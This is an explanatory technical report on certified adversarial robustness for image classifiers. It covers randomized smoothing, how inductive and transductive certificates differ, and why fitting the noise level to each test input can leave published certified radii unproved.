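# Transductive and inductive settings in certified adversarial robustness

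## Certified robustness and the two settings

Certified adversarial robustness is the part of machine learning that tries to prove that small, deliberate changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The field has two settings, which differ in when the classifier becomes final. In the inductive setting, developers fix the classifier before they see any test inputs. In the transductive setting, they first see the test inputs without the labels, and may fit parts of the system to them. The order matters because a robustness proof applies to one particular function, and refitting a system to its inputs may produce a different function for each one.

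### What a certificate proves

An image classifier takes a picture as a vector x of pixel values and returns a class. An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ that, when added to x, changes the classifier's output to a wrong class, yet is so small that x + δ looks like x to a person. "Small" usually refers to the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, of δ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the whole range), a hundred pixels by 25 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8.

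The most successful early defences were empirical. In adversarial training, developers run an attack algorithm during training and teach the network to classify the perturbed inputs it finds correctly. A network that withstands the known attacks may still be vulnerable to others, and stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) note in *MACER* that most of the broken defences relied on gradient masking, which deprives attackers of useful gradients without removing the network's weak points.

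A certificate replaces the search for adversarial perturbations with a proof. Given a classifier and an input x, a certification algorithm returns a radius R such that the classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation δ shorter than R. Zhai and colleagues distinguish this certified radius from the robust radius, which is the true distance from x to the nearest point where the answer changes. Computing the robust radius of a deep network is very hard (for one common norm it is NP-hard), so practical methods compute the certified radius as a lower bound on it. A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence of fragility, because the bound may be loose.

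Robustness measured by attacks can exceed certified robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a certified detector against perturbations built to attack a substitute model. The share of inputs that survived was higher than the certified share in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Part of that margin arises because the survival figure excludes inputs the detector misclassified before the attack. The attacks also used a different norm from the certificates. The paper treats the test as a consistency check, which seems right because a successful attack inside a certified radius would reveal a mistake, but a failed attack would not strengthen the proof.

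### Randomized smoothing

Most of the certificates discussed below come from randomized smoothing, which *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the state of the art in certification because it scales to large networks and works with any architecture. Earlier work proved looser guarantees for the same construction, and Cohen and colleagues then gave the radius formula that later papers use.

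The construction starts from a base classifier f, an ordinary trained network. Take an input x and add Gaussian noise ε to it, independently in every pixel, with standard deviation σ. This σ is the noise level. Over all possible draws of the noise, f returns each class with some probability. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

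Let p denote the probability of that top class. A network trained without noisy images tends to fail on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy copies of the training images.

Their theorem states that if p is above one half, g returns the same class at x + δ for every δ shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability p into a number of standard deviations, giving 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9, and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, an input whose top class wins 90% of the noisy votes has a certified radius of 0.64, and one whose top class wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

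The proof finds the worst possible base classifier. Moving the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that f assigns the top class to a share p of the cloud around x. A Neyman–Pearson argument from hypothesis testing shows that, among all such functions, the one that loses the most of this share when the cloud moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the top class on the side that the cloud is leaving. For this function, the share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). No network with the same p can do worse, so the radius holds for all of them. The argument compares two clouds of the same width σ, both classified by the same f. Cohen and colleagues therefore define σ as constant across inputs.

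They also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger ball from the class probabilities alone. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. The same paper constructs a case in which g gives the same answer everywhere, but the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

The theorem has a longer form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. Replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the short form. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short form never exceeds the long one, and that the long one can certify a radius even when p_A is below one half. Cohen and colleagues lost little by using the short form, because in their experiments most of the votes that did not go to the top class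 went to a single runner-up.

For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, so the certification procedure estimates it from samples:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x (100 in the original experiments) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies (100,000) and count how many of them f assigns to the candidate. Fresh samples are necessary because a class picked for its high count in one sample will tend to look too strong in that sample.
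3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for binomial counts, gives a bound that exceeds the true p with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues set α, the failure probability, to 0.001.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p.

The failure probability comes from the random noise draws and does not depend on the attacker's skill. On a test set of 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, argues that even this rate rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering it takes many more samples.

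Certification is slow. In 2019 it took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image on the much larger ImageNet. Prediction without a radius needs far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the predictor abstained on 12% of the images. The certificate covers g, not the predictor, which only approximates g by sampling. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can therefore still push the vote close to a tie and make the predictor abstain.

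### Why one noise level is a compromise

A certificate proves that an answer is constant within a given radius, but not that it is correct, so evaluations combine radius and correctness. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r; at r = 0 it is the accuracy of g. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counting as zero. For example, if g classifies three of four test inputs correctly, with radii 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, certified accuracy is 75% at radius 0, 50% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1, and the ACR is 0.5. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Zhai and colleagues, who trained networks to maximise the certified radius directly, used the ACR to compare methods, and it became common, although *Average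 Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) rejects it.

Sampling limits how large a certified radius can be. In the best case, f returns the same class on all n = 100,000 noisy copies of an input. The true p may well be 1, but the lower bound from the samples is only α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 3.81, so no input can have a certified radius above about 3.81σ.

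The ceiling rises very slowly with more samples. Ten times as many raise it only to about 4.35σ, and reaching 4σ takes some 218,000 (Cohen and colleagues give the order of magnitude, 10⁵). The failure probability α, by contrast, is easy to reduce. Squaring α and doubling n leaves α^(1/n) unchanged, so twice the samples give the same ceiling with α at one in a million. This considerably weakens the objection about computation in *LipNeXt*, but not the other objection, because no finite sample brings α to zero.

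Disagreement among the samples reduces the radius much more than the ceiling does. If the classifier assigns 1% of the 100,000 copies to other classes, the bound on p drops to about 0.989 and the radius from 3.81σ to about 2.29σ.

The ceiling is proportional to σ, so adding noise raises it. But more noise also lowers certified accuracy at small radii, as Cohen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. In the table of their results, the second column is the ceiling of 3.81σ, and the other columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

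| Noise level σ | Ceiling | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

At σ = 0.25, a quarter of the images still have a certified radius of at least 0.75, but none can have a radius of 1, which is above the ceiling. Raising σ to 1 makes larger radii possible, but the noise hides so much of each picture that accuracy falls from 77% to 47%. The pattern is the same on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, a common image network, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports an accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, with no images certified at radius 1. At σ = 1, accuracy is 45%, and 32% of the images have a radius of at least 1.

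No single σ is best for every input. If f classifies a picture correctly under almost any noise, the picture's radius is at most 0.95 at σ = 0.25 but could reach 3.81 at σ = 1. Now suppose f classifies a picture of a cat correctly in 80% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.25, but mostly as a dog at σ = 1. The lower σ gives a correct answer with a radius of about 0.21, while the higher σ gives a wrong answer. Input-dependent smoothing, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) pursues, lets each input have its own σ. One way to choose that σ is to look at the test input first, which leads from the inductive setting towards the transductive one.

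### Induction and transduction

The two terms are older than the study of adversarial perturbations. Vladimir Vapnik and co-workers pioneered transductive inference in the 1970s. An inductive learner receives labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_l, y_l) and works out a general rule that gives a label for every possible input. The rule is applied to particular cases only afterwards. A transductive learner receives the same examples together with the unlabelled test inputs x*₁, …, x*ₖ, and must find the best list of k labels for exactly those inputs. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that went online later, describes transduction as inference "from particular to particular".

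A camera that recognises people at an office door needs induction, because its rule must exist before new faces arrive. A library sorting a closed archive of scanned letters by subject can use transduction, because every letter is already there and nobody needs labels for letters outside the archive. The unlabelled letters can help with the sorting. If they fall into clear clusters, a boundary between clusters is more plausible than one that cuts through a cluster, even when both separate the labelled letters equally well. Transductive support vector machines apply this principle by choosing the boundary with the widest margin from labelled and unlabelled points together. Joachims (1999) applied them to documents in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*.

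Vapnik preferred transduction because he thought one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards solving the one at hand. *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, a set of his lecture slides, dates this rule to 1995. Under the rule, someone who needs the values of a function at a few given points should not estimate the whole function. His example is a contest to predict which molecules bind to a target. A support vector machine that used only the training data scored 74.5%, and one that also used the unlabelled test molecules scored 82.3%. This was probably a favourable case for transduction, because binding molecules made up 2% of the training set and 24% of the test set, so the test inputs carried information that the training set lacked.

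Other results are less favourable to transduction. Gammerman and colleagues built a transductive classifier that refits a support vector machine with each possible label for the test point and compares the two fits. On 100 handwritten digits it made five errors, against one for the ordinary inductive machine, though they had designed it to give reliable confidence values, not to minimise errors. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, found no systematic advantage for transductive methods in their benchmark. They saw ample evidence that the extra unlabelled data explains the cases where such methods do win, but knew of no results that singled out Vapnik's principle of predicting the test labels directly instead of first learning a general rule.

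In certified robustness, "transductive" covers more than Vapnik's list of labels for the test inputs. The test inputs may also influence the network's weights, the noise level or the shape of the certified regions. A certificate is inductive if developers fixed the classifier without using the test inputs, as Cohen and colleagues did with f and σ, and transductive if they used the test inputs to build it. An attacker who alters a face in front of the office camera does not change the classifier, but one who alters a letter in the archive also changes the data used to build it. The smoothing theorem holds f and σ fixed while x varies, so it does not cover the archive case by itself.

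## Where test inputs can enter, and what the guarantee then covers

Developers can let the test inputs influence a certified system in five places:

- The weights of the network. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, examine defences that receive a batch of unlabelled test inputs and update the network on them before it predicts.
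- The noise level. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, search at each test input for the σ that gives the largest certified radius.
- Stored regions. A system can keep every input it has certified, together with the region around it, and make later predictions agree with the store.
- The number of noise samples. A developer can spend more samples on inputs where the vote is close.
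- The settings behind a published result. A researcher can certify the same inputs under several settings and report the best. Alfarra and colleagues, for instance, chose the starting σ and the number of search steps by cross-validation for the results they tabulate.

Changing the weights, the noise level or the stored regions changes the function that maps images to classes. Changing the number of samples affects only how precisely the defender estimates a radius. A developer who chooses settings on the test set is selecting one function from a short list. Suppose the developer tries σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5 and keeps 0.25 because it scored best. The result is an ordinary smoothed classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies to it at any later input. The reported score may be slightly too high, because the developer used the same images to choose the setting and to evaluate it.

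### Three guarantees

A certificate is incomplete unless it specifies which classifier it covers and when that classifier became final. Let T be the clean test set, x one input in T, and R the certified radius at x. The division into three guarantees below, the recomputation test, and the worked examples are original to this report, while the methods come from the named sources.

1. The defender fixes g before seeing T. For every δ shorter than R, g(x + δ) = g(x).
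2. The defender builds g_T from T and keeps it. For every δ shorter than R, g_T(x + δ) = g_T(x).
3. The defender rebuilds the classifier from whatever arrives. For every δ shorter than R, g_T′(x + δ) = g_T(x), where T′ is T with x replaced by x + δ.

Under guarantee (2) the classifier may depend on x but not on δ, whereas under guarantee (3) δ appears in both the input and the classifier. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason why transductive defences are hard to attack, because perturbations that defeat the current model may fail against the model that the defender fits to them. The classifier's dependence on δ also makes such defences hard to certify, because perturbing x can move the decision boundary.

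A classifier on a line shows that (2) does not imply (3). Suppose the training data are two labelled points, 0 with class A and 10 with class B, and the test set is the single point 4. The defender puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between neighbours among the three points. This is a one-dimensional version of the widest-margin rule in transductive support vector machines. The gaps are 4 and 6, so the boundary falls at 7 and the test point gets class A. If the defender keeps this boundary, the answer stays A for every shift of the test point smaller than 3.

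If an attacker moves the test point to 5.5 before the defender sees it, the gaps become 5.5 and 4.5, the boundary falls at 2.75, and the answer is B. A shift of 1.5 has changed the answer, although the radius under guarantee (2) was 3.

The true radius under guarantee (3) is 1, because the widest gap switches to the other side of the test point when that point passes 5. An inductive learner that used only the two training points would put the boundary at 5, and its radius at the test point would also be 1. In this example, transduction therefore does not increase the radius against an attacker who acts before the defender draws the boundary. The larger radius comes entirely from assuming that the attacker acts afterward.

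Guarantee (3) does not imply (2) either. A defender could always place the boundary one unit to the right of the test point and assign class A to everything left of the boundary. The test point then gets class A wherever the attacker moves it, so guarantee (3) holds at every radius, but guarantee (2) holds only up to radius 1. This classifier is useless, but it can satisfy the guarantees because they require only that the prediction stay constant, not that it be correct. Guarantee (1) implies the other two because it is the special case in which g_T is the same for every T.

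A defender who receives only x + δ cannot build g_T, because T contains x, and so needs guarantee (1) or (3). Chen and colleagues formalise this order of events as a game. The attacker takes the clean test set, perturbs each input within the allowed distance, and gives the perturbed inputs to the defender without labels. The defender fits a model to them, and a referee measures the model's accuracy on the same inputs. The attacker knows the defender's algorithm, but not the random choices the defender makes after the attack.

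The attacker in this game may move every input, but guarantee (3) allows only one to move. A certificate for a whole batch must therefore be stronger than (3). Adding a second test point at 9 to the example shows the difference. The gaps are then 4, 5 and 1, the boundary is at 6.5, and the point at 4 gets class A. If the attacker moves only the second point, from 9 to 7.9, the gaps become 4, 3.9 and 2.1. The boundary moves to 2, and the point at 4 gets class B even though it has not moved.

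*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) presents UCAN, which gives each pixel its own noise level. In its most flexible version, a small network computes those levels from the image, and the certificate has form (2). The proof computes the levels from the clean x and holds them constant for every perturbed version of x because, as Hong and colleagues correctly explain, the clean and perturbed inputs must go through the same smoothed classifier. However, their prediction algorithm recomputes the levels from the input it receives. If that input is x + δ, the system runs g_T′, but the certificate was about g_T. Two simpler versions of UCAN avoid this problem by using the same pattern of levels for every image, which gives guarantee (1).

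### The recomputation test

Any certified method can be tested against guarantee (3) by replacing a clean test input with its perturbed version and rerunning everything that depends on the test inputs. The certified prediction must stay the same for every perturbation inside the certified radius. Trying a few perturbations can reveal a false certificate, but showing that a method passes requires a proof.

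Smoothing with a fixed σ, as in the original method of Cohen and colleagues, passes the test, apart from the failure probability α that comes with sampling. The defender draws new noise around x + δ, but f and σ don't change, so the smoothing theorem applies directly.

Drawing extra noise samples for hard inputs also leaves the guarantee valid. The extra samples don't change g or the class g(x). They only tighten the estimate of p, the probability of g's top class, which may increase the reported radius. Using fewer samples is equally safe. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) criticises an earlier way of speeding up certification for greatly reducing the certified radii of specific inputs, but those smaller radii are still valid. The predictor may still abstain more often at x + δ than at x, as it may with any fixed number of samples.

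Retrying certification on the same image can make a false certificate more likely even when the classifier does not change, because each new estimate of p can be wrong. Suppose a developer certifies a hard image with up to ten fresh batches of noise, each at α = 0.001, and reports the first batch that gives a positive radius. The chance of a false certificate can then reach about 1%. Using α/10 for each batch would keep the total chance to at most 0.1%.

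The third case is a σ that depends on distances to training points. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) use a noise level that grows with the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images. When x becomes x + δ, these distances change and so does σ. The classifier is still inductive, because the training images and the formula are fixed before any test input arrives and together assign a σ to every possible image. However, the theorem for constant σ no longer applies. Súkeník and colleagues instead prove that the guarantee holds within a smaller radius, which allows for the worst change in σ their formula permits. In one of their settings, σ can change by at most about 1% over a distance of 1.

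Optimising σ at each test input, by contrast, gives a radius that proves guarantee (2) but leaves (3) open. The radius computed at x is valid for the classifier that keeps the σ found at x. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their search chooses a new σ for every input, including inputs inside the certified region of x, and that one of those may get a different class. The method therefore fails the test. Adding stored regions would not change that, because the rerun also rebuilds the store from x + δ, which leaves no region around x to force the old class. Stored regions help only if the system has already certified the clean x and still has its region in the store.

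Both methods use the test input to choose σ, and both can be rules. A search that always starts from the same σ and uses the same random draws will return one definite σ for each picture, just as the distance formula does. The important difference is that Súkeník and colleagues know how fast their σ can change and include that limit in the radius, while nobody has such a limit for the search.

This points to a general relation between guarantees (1) and (3), which is again the author's own inference. If the other test inputs are held constant, the answer that the defender gives after rebuilding everything with x in the test set is an ordinary function of x, h(x). Guarantee (3) for the rebuilt classifier is then the same statement as guarantee (1) for h. In the example on the line with one test point, h(x) is A below 5 and B above 5. Transductive defences that face perturbed inputs must therefore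 still prove that h is constant around x, and h is usually far more complicated than a network smoothed with one σ.

Updating weights on a test batch is the hardest of the five cases. Changing x to x + δ changes the batch the defender trains on and so produces a different network, whose predictions may differ at x + δ and at every other input. A smoothing certificate for the updated network treats its weights as constant, so it establishes guarantee (2). Passing the recomputation test would also require a bound on how training is affected by one changed input, or by many if the attacker controls the batch.

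### Why certifying at a particular input is not transductive

Certifying a particular input does not by itself make the setting transductive. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the standard task as deciding whether a classifier's decision at a particular x is robust, so the classifier comes before the task. With a fixed noise level σ, certification changes neither σ nor the base classifier f, and the smoothed classifier g would give the same answer at x if nobody had certified it.

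In randomized smoothing, the radius depends on the clean input x because it comes from class probabilities estimated at x. Hong and colleagues argue from this that the method inherently depends on the clean input, but it does not follow that the classifier may also depend on x. With a fixed σ, the radius still varies with x, while the classifier is the same for every input.

If g is fixed, the defender can use a certificate without having the clean input. Suppose a picture z arrives, possibly after an attack, and the procedure returns a radius of 0.6. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within 0.6 of z. If the attacker moved the picture by less than 0.6, the clean original lies inside that ball, and g would have given it the same class. This reasoning fails when the defender fits σ to z. The certificate then applies only to the classifier that uses z's σ, but the clean original would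 have received its own σ and might have received another class.

### When the clean inputs come first

Guarantee (2) suffices when the defender receives the inputs clean, the attacker acts only afterwards, and the defender keeps using the classifier built from the clean inputs. The library with its closed archive of scanned letters can meet these conditions. It receives the scans clean, adapts a network to them, certifies each letter and then freezes the network. If someone later tampers with a scan, the frozen network still assigns the letter its original class as long as the change is smaller than the certified radius. But if the library retrains the network on the archive after the tampering, it replaces g_T with g_T′ and loses the guarantee.

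Individual noise levels are harder to reuse than one frozen network. To classify a tampered letter, the library must use the σ it fitted to the clean scan, so it must know which letter it has. A catalogue number would identify the letter, but the library could then also look up the class it recorded when the letter arrived, which no perturbation could change. The certificate is useful only when the classifier can safely receive the right σ but not the class. For example, a small camera might compute σ from the clean picture and send it over a protected channel, while a remote server does the slower classification. This seems a narrow use for a method that researchers usually present as a general defence.

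A defender can also exploit clean inputs by changing the input and leaving the classifier alone. Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, consider an attacker who intercepts a picture on its way from a camera to a classifier. Before transmission, a second network, small enough in principle to run in the camera's firmware, slightly alters the picture. Frosio and Kautz train this network to alter pictures so that the classifier gives the right answer under every perturbation up to a chosen size. They check this by propagating bounds through the classifier's layers, not with random noise. In the version for existing classifiers, the receiving server runs the same classifier for everyone, so it needs neither the clean picture nor any setting fitted to it. The certificate is guarantee (1), applied at the altered picture.

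The defence works only if the camera processes the image before the attacker perturbs it. Frosio and Kautz assume that the defence runs in a protected environment, and they distinguish attacks on the transmission from attacks on physical objects, which they did not test. In a physical attack, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, the camera never has a clean image and can compute only from x + δ. Sometimes the defender can act before the image is captured, by designing the object. Frosio and Kautz do this for printed characters, altering their shapes so that a text-recognition system reads them correctly even after an attack on the captured image.

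Most live systems never receive the clean input separately. The camera at the office door captures a face once, with or without an attacker's changes, and has no earlier picture to build on. Even when clean inputs do come first, it can be difficult to keep the same classifier. Súkeník and colleagues imagine phones that each store their own certified inputs. Without synchronisation, one phone may certify x while another misclassifies an input inside the certified region. They also note that a camera guarding a building would have to keep the same model for its whole working life, because a restart would erase what the earlier guarantees relied on. A constant σ, or a σ(x) given by a fixed formula, doesn't depend on earlier inputs, so the certificate holds on any device at any time.

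Benchmarks make these differences easy to miss because a researcher has the whole clean test set and can compute a certificate of form (2) for any method, including one whose users will receive only perturbed inputs. The prediction algorithm is the best place to check for them. If it takes only the received image and computes the noise level or the weights from it, then a certificate that holds them constant applies to a different classifier.

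## Fitting the noise level to each test input

No single noise level σ suits every test image, so Alfarra and colleagues search for a separate σ at each input x and leave the base classifier f unchanged. They proposed the method in 2020 and published it in 2022.

### The search

Let p_A(σ) be the probability of the top class when x receives noise of level σ, and p_B(σ) that of the runner-up. The search tries to find

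σ*(x) = the σ that maximises (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A(σ)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B(σ))].

This is the long form of the radius formula, with x and f fixed and σ varying. Raising σ increases the factor in front, but it often brings the two probabilities closer together. Suppose there are two classes, and the top class wins 99% of the noisy votes at σ = 0.25, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are then 0.58, 0.82 and 0.52, so σ = 0.5 gives the largest radius of the three.

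In their objective, Alfarra and colleagues define A as the class that the smoothed classifier returns at a starting noise level σ₀. They infer that the best σ cannot give a smaller radius than σ₀ does, because σ₀ is one of the candidates.

They maximize this objective by gradient ascent. Vote counts are unsuitable for this because they change in jumps, so the search averages the network's class probabilities instead. Súkeník and colleagues note that the radius formula also holds for a classifier smoothed this way.

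A second difficulty is that the noise distribution itself depends on σ, which makes simple gradient estimates very erratic. Alfarra and colleagues use the standard reparameterisation trick, writing the noise as σε̂, where ε̂ is drawn from N(0, I), which doesn't depend on σ. For a given draw of ε̂, the noisy image x + σε̂ changes smoothly with σ, so ordinary backpropagation gives the derivative with respect to σ.

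The whole procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Set σ to σ₀, the noise level used in training f (0.12, 0.25 or 0.5 on CIFAR-10).
2. Draw n noise images ε̂, run f on each x + σε̂, and average the outputs.
3. Take the two largest averages as p_A and p_B and compute the radius. The published code first clamps both values to the range from 0.02 to 0.98.
4. Add 0.0001 times the gradient of the radius to σ. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K updates.
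5. Certify x with the final σ by the ordinary procedure, with the sample sizes and failure probability that Cohen and colleagues used.

In most of the experiments, n is 1, so each update relies on a single noisy copy. The updates add little time. With K = 900, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.8 seconds on average instead of 1.6, and with K = 400, an ImageNet image took 136 seconds instead of 109.5.

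The step size and the clamp together limit how far σ can move. If f classifies the noisy copies with near certainty, the clamp fixes the computed radius at 2.05σ, and each update adds about 0.0002 to σ, or about 0.18 over 900 updates. Alfarra and colleagues show one image whose σ rose from 0.25 to 0.423 and another whose σ fell from 0.5 to 0.368.

### The reported gains

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with the method of Cohen and colleagues. Both rows use the same weights and differ only in the σ used for certification.

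| | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 79.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 29.2% | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0% | 0.591 |
| Fitted σ | 77.2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 27.6% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 0.784 |

Each accuracy in the table is the best among networks trained at three noise levels, and the second row also uses the best number of updates K. Choosing K this way favours the fitted σ somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a gain of nine points at radius 0.75. The accuracy at radius 2 is zero because the sampling ceiling is 1.91 for σ = 0.5. An image can only reach radius 2 if the search raises its σ above 0.52.

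The gains appeared on more than one dataset and with more than one training method. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, and the ACR from 1.098 to 1.257. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to maximise the certified radius, accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43.6% to 52.3%. Alfarra and colleagues also fitted σ to each image during training. This raised the 47.8% in the table to 50.4%, although the ACR fell slightly, to 0.764.

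The drop from 79.9% to 77.2% at radius 0 is surprising, because the written objective keeps the class predicted at σ₀. However, the algorithm does not enforce this. At each update it uses the class with the largest average in the latest draw, so σ can move to a level where the predicted class changes or the certification abstains. This probably accounts for at least part of the drop.

### Insta-RS and ANCER

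Two related methods followed in 2021. One of them, *Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021), replaced gradient ascent with a search from several starting points. According to Súkeník and colleagues, who describe the algorithm in detail, the starting variances range from 1 to 16 times a base value, so the starting σ can be up to four times the base level. Each run has its own random step size and keeps stepping until the estimated radius falls. The method then uses the noise level with the largest estimated radius across all runs.

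Each estimate uses 500 noisy copies. Súkeník and colleagues considered this more sensible than using one copy per update, and they expected the multiple starts to find better noise levels. However, they found no published code, and they suspected from the text that the method computed its final radii from raw averages, without a lower confidence bound. If so, the radii would lack the usual protection against sampling error even for a constant σ. Chen Chen, the first author, withdrew the paper in September 2021.

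Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, gave every pixel value its own noise level. With levels θ₁, …, θ_d for the d pixel values, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Its half-width along pixel i is θᵢr, where r is the part of the radius formula that depends on the class probabilities. *ANCER* chooses the levels to

maximise r · (θ₁θ₂ ⋯ θ_d)^(1/d), subject to θᵢr ≥ r_iso for every i.

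The objective is to maximise the geometric mean of the half-widths, which grows with the volume of the ellipsoid. The constant r_iso is the best radius that a single σ can achieve at the same input, so the constraint makes the ellipsoid contain the ball from the simpler single-σ method. However, the implementation solves only a relaxed version of this problem, then passes the fitted noise levels to the ordinary certification procedure.

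A certified region with a larger volume does not necessarily give more protection in the worst direction. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-widths 1 and 4 has four times the area of a circle of radius 1, but an attacker who moves the input along the short axis still leaves the certified region after a distance of 1.

Both methods fit the noise to each test input, as Alfarra and colleagues do, so Súkeník and colleagues reject the certificates of all three for the same reason.

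### Why the usual radius is unproved

The smoothing theorem assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ. But a system that receives x + δ runs the search again and may choose a smaller σ, so that it takes its vote over copies with less noise.

The difference between the clouds matters when f assigns a different class to a small region near x. Only a few of the copies in a wide cloud will land in that region, so they will hardly affect the vote. A narrow cloud centred inside the region may lie almost entirely within it, so nearly all its copies get the other class.

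Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a counterexample in the plane. The base classifier returns 1 inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin and 0 elsewhere. The point to certify is (50, 0), where the classifier returns 0.

At (50, 0) the objective rises with σ over the whole plotted range, from 0 to 100, so the final σ depends on how long the search runs. Suppose it stops at σ = 25. About 1 noisy copy in 9,200 then lands in the disc, so the probability of class 0 is about 0.99989 and the radius is 25 × 3.70, or about 92. Using 100,000 samples and a lower confidence bound would reduce the radius to roughly 87. Either radius is large enough to include the origin, which is 50 away.

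Suppose the test input is the origin and the search starts at σ = 0.25. Of the noisy copies, 99.97% land in the disc, so the system returns class 1. A smaller σ would give a larger radius, so the search reduces σ further, and the class stays the same. With the clamp in the published code, σ would instead rise to about 0.36, but 98% of the copies would still land in the disc. The certificate at (50, 0) guarantees class 0 for every point within 92, but the origin gets class 1, so the certificate is false for the system that fits σ to each input.

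| Input | σ | Copies landing in the disc | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 25 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Origin | 0.25 | 99.97% | 1 |
| Origin | 25 | 0.08% | 0 |

With σ = 25 everywhere, as in the last row, the certificate would be true but worthless. Wherever the cloud is placed, at most 0.08% of its copies fall in the disc, so the smoothed classifier would return 0 at every point of the plane, including those inside the disc. The large radius at (50, 0) therefore describes a classifier that returns only one of the two classes, while the system in use still returns both.

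Súkeník and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat extreme. With the step size and clamp in Alfarra and colleagues' code, raising σ from 0.25 to 25 would take about 120,000 updates. But dividing all lengths by 100 makes the search much shorter. The disc then has radius 0.01, the point to certify is (0.5, 0), and both searches start at σ = 0.0025.

After 900 updates, σ at (0.5, 0) would be about 0.19, with a radius of about 0.74. The origin, only 0.5 away, would keep a σ of about 0.004 and still get class 1. The example starts from a σ far below any that researchers use for images, and it has two dimensions, while an image has thousands. But it shows that a certificate can be false without an enormous σ or an unusually long search.

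For trained image networks the argument is less direct. Súkeník and colleagues show that in high dimensions a proof is possible only if σ differs very little between neighbouring inputs, and they doubt that such an unstable search keeps the differences that small. This is good reason to regard the published radii as unproved, although it does not show that a particular CIFAR-10 certificate is false. Alfarra and colleagues added a memory of certified regions in their published version to repair the guarantee.

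### Problems with the search itself

Even if σ stayed constant after the search, the search could return a bad value, because the objective often has no maximum. If one class covers almost all of the input space far from x, a large enough noise cloud will fall mostly in that class. That class's probability then stays high as the factor σ/2 increases, so the computed radius grows without limit.

The number of updates K determines how closely the search approaches the best σ and, if the objective has no maximum, also stops σ from growing indefinitely. Alfarra and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose steadily with K, especially at large radii, and took this as a sign of better solutions to the optimisation problem. Accuracy could also rise this way if the objective had no maximum, so the rise alone does not show that the search was approaching a best σ.

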